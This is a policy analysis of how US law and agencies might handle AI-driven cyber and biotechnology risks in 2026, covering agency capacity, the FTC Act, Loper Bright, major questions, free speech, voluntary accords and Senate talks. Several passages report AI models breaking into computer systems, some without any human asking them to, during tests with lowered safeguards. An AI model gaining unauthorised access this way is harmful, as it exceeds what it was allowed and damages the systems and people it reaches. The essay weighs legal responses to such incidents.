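Biotechnology is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. It is spread across health, agriculture and industry, so no single agency is responsible for all of it. Starks (2026) reports in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* that two large companies, Amgen and Boston Scientific, disclosed cyberattacks in the summer of 2026.

Although biotechnology has no sector of its own, the proposed reporting rule would still cover some biotechnology companies. Amgen, which makes medicines, and Boston Scientific, which makes medical devices, both belong to the health sector and are large enough for the rule to apply. A small company that makes DNA to order for industrial customers might not clearly belong to any sector and might be too small to meet the rule's general size test, even though a hacker who tampered with its screening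 system could do a great deal of harm.

Lawmakers from both parties introduced two bills in September to protect biotechnology companies and genomic data. One would have the Department of Homeland Security identify the main biotechnology companies, contact them and plan for their protection. The other would treat systems that hold genomic data as critical infrastructure, require joint exercises and give CISA new staff for this work. Neither bill would create a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector.

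That is probably the right choice, because a new sector would need people to run it, and the existing sectors already compete for CISA's attention. But the first bill depends heavily on contact with companies, and the administration's 2027 budget would cut the CISA staff who do that work. If Congress passed the bill and accepted the cuts, biotechnology would have a named lead, but that lead would have few staff.

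### How to test capacity

A reviewer can test whether an agency could use a power by checking five things.

The law or order should name a lead office, not just a department. When Horizon described Treasury's new clearinghouse in June, little public information was available about which office would run it.

If a task has no budget line, an official who says the agency will pay for it from existing funds should be able to say what the agency will stop doing. The June order included no funding.

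*Trained staff.* The reviewer needs to know which skills an agency has, as well as how many people. CSET found that the aviation regulator had broad powers but apparently lacked the AI experts to apply them. The federal disaster agency has a similar problem with experience. It lost about 17 per cent of its staff and 58 of its roughly 100 senior executives, according to GAO findings reported in ASIS International's *FEMA Workforce Reductions Affected Emergency Response Capacity, GAO Finds*.

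An agency must be able to learn of the events that allow it to use a power. If it relies on voluntary reports, the reviewer should ask what happens when a company has a reason not to report.

An agency that has used a power recently has probably solved the practical problems of using it. If an agency has never used the power, an exercise is the next best evidence that it can.

CISA's power over civilian agencies and Treasury's clearinghouse come out of these checks very differently.

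| Check | CISA directives to civilian agencies | Treasury's AI clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Named lead | CISA, under an acting director | Treasury; office unclear in June 2026 |
| Budget line | CISA's annual budget, unsettled for 2027 | None in the order |
| Trained staff | About a third fewer than in 2024 | Little public information |
| Access to data | Agencies must report incidents | Companies choose what to share |
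| Past use | Three emergency directives in 2025 and a binding directive in February 2026 | New; Treasury has coordinated incident response for the financial sector |

In an August 2026 letter, five House Democrats asked GAO to carry out a review of this kind at CISA (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). They asked how the workforce has changed over five years, how programmes have changed as a result, what data CISA uses to plan its staffing, and whether its staffing strategy matches its present and future duties. A reviewer could usefully put the same questions to almost any agency. GAO had not decided whether to do the review when the letter became public.

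The letter leaves out exercises, which may be the quickest way to find a capacity gap. Agencies could run something like the Wasil scenarios with the real officials. For example, they could give CISA's duty officer a report that an AI model had broken into a water company, then time how long it takes to find someone who can examine the model, find a lawyer who knows which orders CISA can give, and reach someone at the developer.

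## Whether to rely on existing law or write new law

At the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a joint hearing of two subcommittees on December 2, members asked witnesses how the government should respond to a series of break-ins by AI systems. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed out that fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers are already crimes. He wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones", White reports. Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

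### The case for existing law

Burlison asked a question, but others defend existing law outright. In its study of aviation, CSET calls it "the most effective strategy" for governing AI in regulated industries, "at least in the near term". Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who now works at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, urged Congress at the hearing to "put our existing laws to work". Their arguments and Burlison's combine into a case with four premises:

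1. Most of the harms people fear from AI are already illegal.
2. Agencies can use the powers they have sooner than Congress can create new ones.
3. Agencies that know an industry can adapt their rules to the AI used in it.
4. New statutes may duplicate old ones, or be out of date when they take effect.

#### Most of the harms are already illegal

Existing law applies to deliberate misuse of AI. A thief who uses AI to break into a bank's computers commits the same crime as any other hacker. Existing law applies less clearly when a model acts without instructions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases no human had asked the model to break in.

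Chilson replied that such incidents "trace back to human decisions". People designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and the law can require them to take reasonable care. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has also said that companies contributed to the break-ins by deliberately lowering safeguards during tests.

Chilson's reply relies on negligence, which doesn't require proof of intent. That works reasonably well when a victim has suffered a loss and can sue. But negligence law usually makes a company pay after the harm is done, and it gives officials no power to examine a model before release. Damages beyond what the company owns also add no deterrence. A developer that could cause ten times the harm it could pay for has no more financial reason to be careful than one that could cause just enough to bankrupt it.

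A fair argument for relying on existing law is that punishment can prevent harm. A company that expects lawsuits will test its products and buy insurance, and its insurer may insist on further checks. This may be enough for ordinary data breaches, but it is much less reassuring for an engineered epidemic, where no later payment would repair the damage. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the hacking law to make developers criminally liable. That would close the gap over intent, but prosecutors would still have to wait for a break-in.

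#### Existing powers are quicker to use

Burlison worried that Congress might spend two or three years on a rule for a technology that "will probably look entirely different by the time it goes into effect". Officials have moved faster by using existing laws. According to panelists cited in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (Miller, 2026), by August 2026 state attorneys general were applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents, and the Trump administration was using export controls to pressure developers.

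But an existing power is not always ready to use. Congress passed the cyber incident reporting law in 2022, but it does not require companies to report until CISA finishes its rule. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the hearing that until then, incidents at private companies "might be reported in some soda straw way".

Both sides can use this example. Having a statute doesn't guarantee speed, but this statute was itself new four years ago, and Burlison fears that the next new law would also start slowly. The useful distinction is between enforcement and regulation, because prosecutors and the FTC can open a case under a statute as it stands, while an agency that must first write a regulation may take as long as Congress would to pass a new law.

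#### Expert agencies can adapt

CSET observes that virtually every sector that might use AI already has a federal regulator, and those regulators know things about aircraft or medicines that a new AI agency would need years to learn. The main objection to relying on them comes from CSET's study, which found that an aviation regulator apparently lacked enough AI experts and good ways to test AI systems. But a new agency would recruit from the same small pool of experts and lack the same tests, so this is a weak reason to prefer one.

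A general-purpose model still on its developer's servers is a harder problem because it doesn't belong to any sector. CSET's claim is about AI as industries use it, so it doesn't cover this case. Citing the claim against all legislation on frontier models applies it too widely.

#### New statutes duplicate or age

Training-compute thresholds show how quickly a technical definition can become outdated. Duplication is also a concern. In November, the White House's AI task force asked for incident-reporting rules that overlap less.

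Old statutes also become outdated, though. Congress can write a duty in general terms and leave the details to an agency, but Mark and Scher warn that agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so this only partly solves the problem. A duty to take reasonable care against grave risks would last longer than a rule based on a number of computing operations, but companies would find it harder to know whether they had complied.

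### What the FTC could do

Chilson's main example of an existing tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

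The FTC has long used section 5 against companies with poor data security, and a federal appeals court upheld this use in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The agency could therefore investigate how a developer secures its test systems without a new statute. Because the unfairness test includes likely injury, the FTC could act before a break-in, which makes section 5 more preventive than the criminal law.

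Section 5 of the FTC Act has three limits here. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. Its orders must also be clear enough to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order to maintain a reasonable security programme because it was too vague, and an order to keep a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason. Finally, the injury must be to consumers, which fits a leak of customer records much better than a model's help with a biological weapon.

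Chilson thought it possible that current law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms". If so, White reports, Chilson thought the FTC could try to set a "clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks from frontier AI". The FTC can make rules about unfair practices, but its procedure is slow, and a duty covering catastrophes would be an ambitious use of a consumer protection law. Congress could create the same duty with much less legal risk.

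### The case for new law

Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to act directly. Plummer's proposal, as Johnson reports it, would require developers to test how well their strongest models can hack before releasing them, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the safeguards.

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House proposed something similar in November. Their outline for a SAFE AI Act would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose how they use AI to carry out AI research, with civil penalties for violations. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI's support weakens the claim that mandatory rules would be unworkable,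 but it doesn't show that the rules would be good for everybody, because a large developer can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

One argument for new law is that existing statutes leave gaps that interpretation can't close. Even a generous reading of export law won't let officials stop a company that trains a model with private money and sells it only to Americans. The objection is that many gaps don't come from the statutes. The Agriculture Department failed to cover the engineered bluegrass because of its own regulation, and the aviation regulator mainly needed experts and better tests, so a new statute would have been the wrong remedy for either. Before drafting a bill, a legislator should ask whether the agency could close the gap by itself.

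Supporters of new law also argue that officials who lack a suitable legal power will stretch one that doesn't fit. The Center for American Progress calls the June 2026 export order unprecedented, and the order left other developers unsure what would prompt another.

But officials can abuse a new power too. An administration with the power to block AI models could easily use it to punish a company. A statute can reduce this risk by setting criteria, requiring written reasons and providing a quick appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. The argument therefore supports a new statute only if it is carefully written.

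### Legal limits on stretching a statute

#### Loper Bright and the end of deference

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not clearly require these companies to pay for them. *Chevron* deference would have favoured the agency, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in this case, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

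Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it since the statute was new. A new reading adopted to deal with AI would carry the least weight. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term, and courts still review an agency's factual findings fairly leniently. A judge would probably defer to government scientists on how dangerous a model is, but not on whether model weights are a "material" under the Defense Production Act.

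#### Major questions

The major questions doctrine also requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a very large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used section on pollution limits to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large change, and noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme.

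Mark and Scher argue, partly from this doctrine, that requiring approval before release needs a new statute. They are probably right about a general licensing system, but their conclusion would be too broad if applied to smaller steps, such as an FTC case against one developer or a survey of the industry. In the 2026 tariff ruling under IEEPA, the justices were also divided on how the doctrine applies to national security.

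Failed legislation can weaken an agency's legal position. If Congress debates a power to block AI models and doesn't enact it, a company could later cite that history against an agency that claims the same power under an old statute. Private negotiations that never produced a bill would be weaker evidence than a defeated bill.

#### Free speech

This First Amendment limit applies to new statutes too. The courts in *Junger v. Daley* and *Bernstein v. Department of State* treated encryption source code as protected speech, though the appeals court's decision in *Bernstein* is no longer binding precedent.

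Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not model weights. They also expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech. A rule about a model's answers would therefore be harder to defend than a rule about who may receive its weights.

The legal risk also depends on how the government restricts publication. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher expect that classifying AI research as secret would count as a prior restraint, so the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They think courts would be more willing to accept an approval process for releasing models if it had proper procedural safeguards.

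The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for imposing secrecy on research. In 1979 a federal judge relied on it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case some months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. Even a statute written to protect secrets may achieve little once several people know them. AI research would be difficult to contain this way because many companies and universities conduct it at once.

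### The 2026 voluntary commitments

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with AI developers to new legal duties. On September 29, 2026, the president and technology executives signed an accord on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the accord includes board oversight and leaves room for later federal legislation.

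The accord is voluntary, although its signatories called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). President Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would be on it.

The accord is separate from the early access framework that the June executive order called for. Officials reportedly finished that framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that this left developers of open-weight models unsure whether they could submit their models, and that some feared customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval. During the reported 30-day review, a company might have to limit its own employees' access to the model.

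In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release the framework, arguing that Congress needs to see it while deciding what to put into law. LaCasse reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

Agreements like these can start quickly, and the parties can revise them as models change. Critics say that a company can also leave when a promise becomes expensive, and that the next president can lose interest. Statutes can lapse too, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025, but Congress, not the company, sets the expiration date in advance.

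The FTC might be able to enforce some of the promises. If a developer tells customers that outside auditors check its models and no auditor does, that could be deceptive under section 5. The FTC has brought similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow privacy programmes for transferring data from Europe. But it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "work to ensure" something. A company could also announce its withdrawal from the accord, and its customers would then have no promise to rely on.

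### The task force's liability recommendations

The case for relying on existing law depends on agencies enforcing it. On November 12, the White House's AI task force discussed how to get critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

The task force then recommended that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also wanted infrastructure operators to have more protection from punitive action by regulators. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a CSIS newsletter, describes the intended beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven attacks. But according to Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles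 jouer en paix*, the task force encourages regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

A hospital that fears a fine may hide an attack, so protecting it could give the government information it would otherwise never get. However, protecting the developer of the model that carried out the attack would remove part of the deterrent that the first premise for existing law depends on. A protection that covers anyone who reports in good faith could benefit the developer too.

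These are recommendations, so agencies can still enforce their rules. Regulatory flexibility would not by itself stop victims or state attorneys general from suing. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a separate law that supports sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies may share less, whatever the task force recommends.

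Some Democrats instead want to increase developers' liability. In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The Senate negotiations

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026. Aides and a lobbyist described its main ideas to reporters, and the negotiators may have changed them since.

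US Senate negotiators considered imposing a duty of care on AI developers, who would have to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". Under the proposal, the government could seek to block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The negotiators also considered letting the Commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

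Such a bill would address the domestic gap by letting officials ask for evidence before any harm occurred and giving them a lawful way to stop a release. The courts' role would also make the bill easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, since a judge could check the government's reasons.

The drawback is that the draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In September, California enacted laws on independent assessment of frontier models and on a register of AI auditors, though the register need not exist until January 2029. If Congress overrode such laws and the federal duty proved weak, the country could be less protected than before. A company that operates in every state has a reasonable interest in a single set of rules, but Congress could limit the override to subjects that the federal law covers.

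The talks had stalled by September 29. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. There still appears to have been no agreed bill by early December, when House members were describing bills in preparation.

### Reviewing first, or doing both at once

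Burlison's question suggests a middle position of reviewing existing law first and legislating only where the review finds a gap. This avoids writing a statute for a problem that an agency could solve by issuing a regulation or hiring more engineers. The review also gives Congress a better record to cite if a company challenges a new law.

The review could become a reason to do nothing. Most agencies apparently never filed the inventory of their AI powers that was due in 2021. A legislator who wants to review first should therefore set a deadline, require draft legislation for each gap, and decide in advance when Congress will consider it, because a call for review without these commitments is hard to distinguish from opposition to any new law.

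Congress could also review and legislate at the same time. S. 3741 takes this approach to biotechnology by combining mandatory DNA screening with the wider review in section 6. The objection is that Congress may choose the wrong rule before it knows the review's findings, and companies will then build their systems around that rule.

That objection is stronger for some rules than for others. A duty to report serious AI incidents would be fairly cheap, and Congress could repeal it later without much harm. Reviewers would also learn from the reports how often models break into computers and why, which they need to know to judge whether computer-crime law is adequate. Testing before release is more expensive, but the results would also help reviewers judge existing law. A general licensing system would be expensive to build, hard to dismantle and open to abuse, so the case is stronger for waiting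 until a review has shown what narrower powers could not do.

The harm from waiting to legislate also depends on the threat. After an ordinary cyberattack, Congress can usually study what happened and amend the law before the next one. But a new law can't undo the publication of model weights that could help start an epidemic, so Congress has more reason to act on incomplete evidence about that threat.
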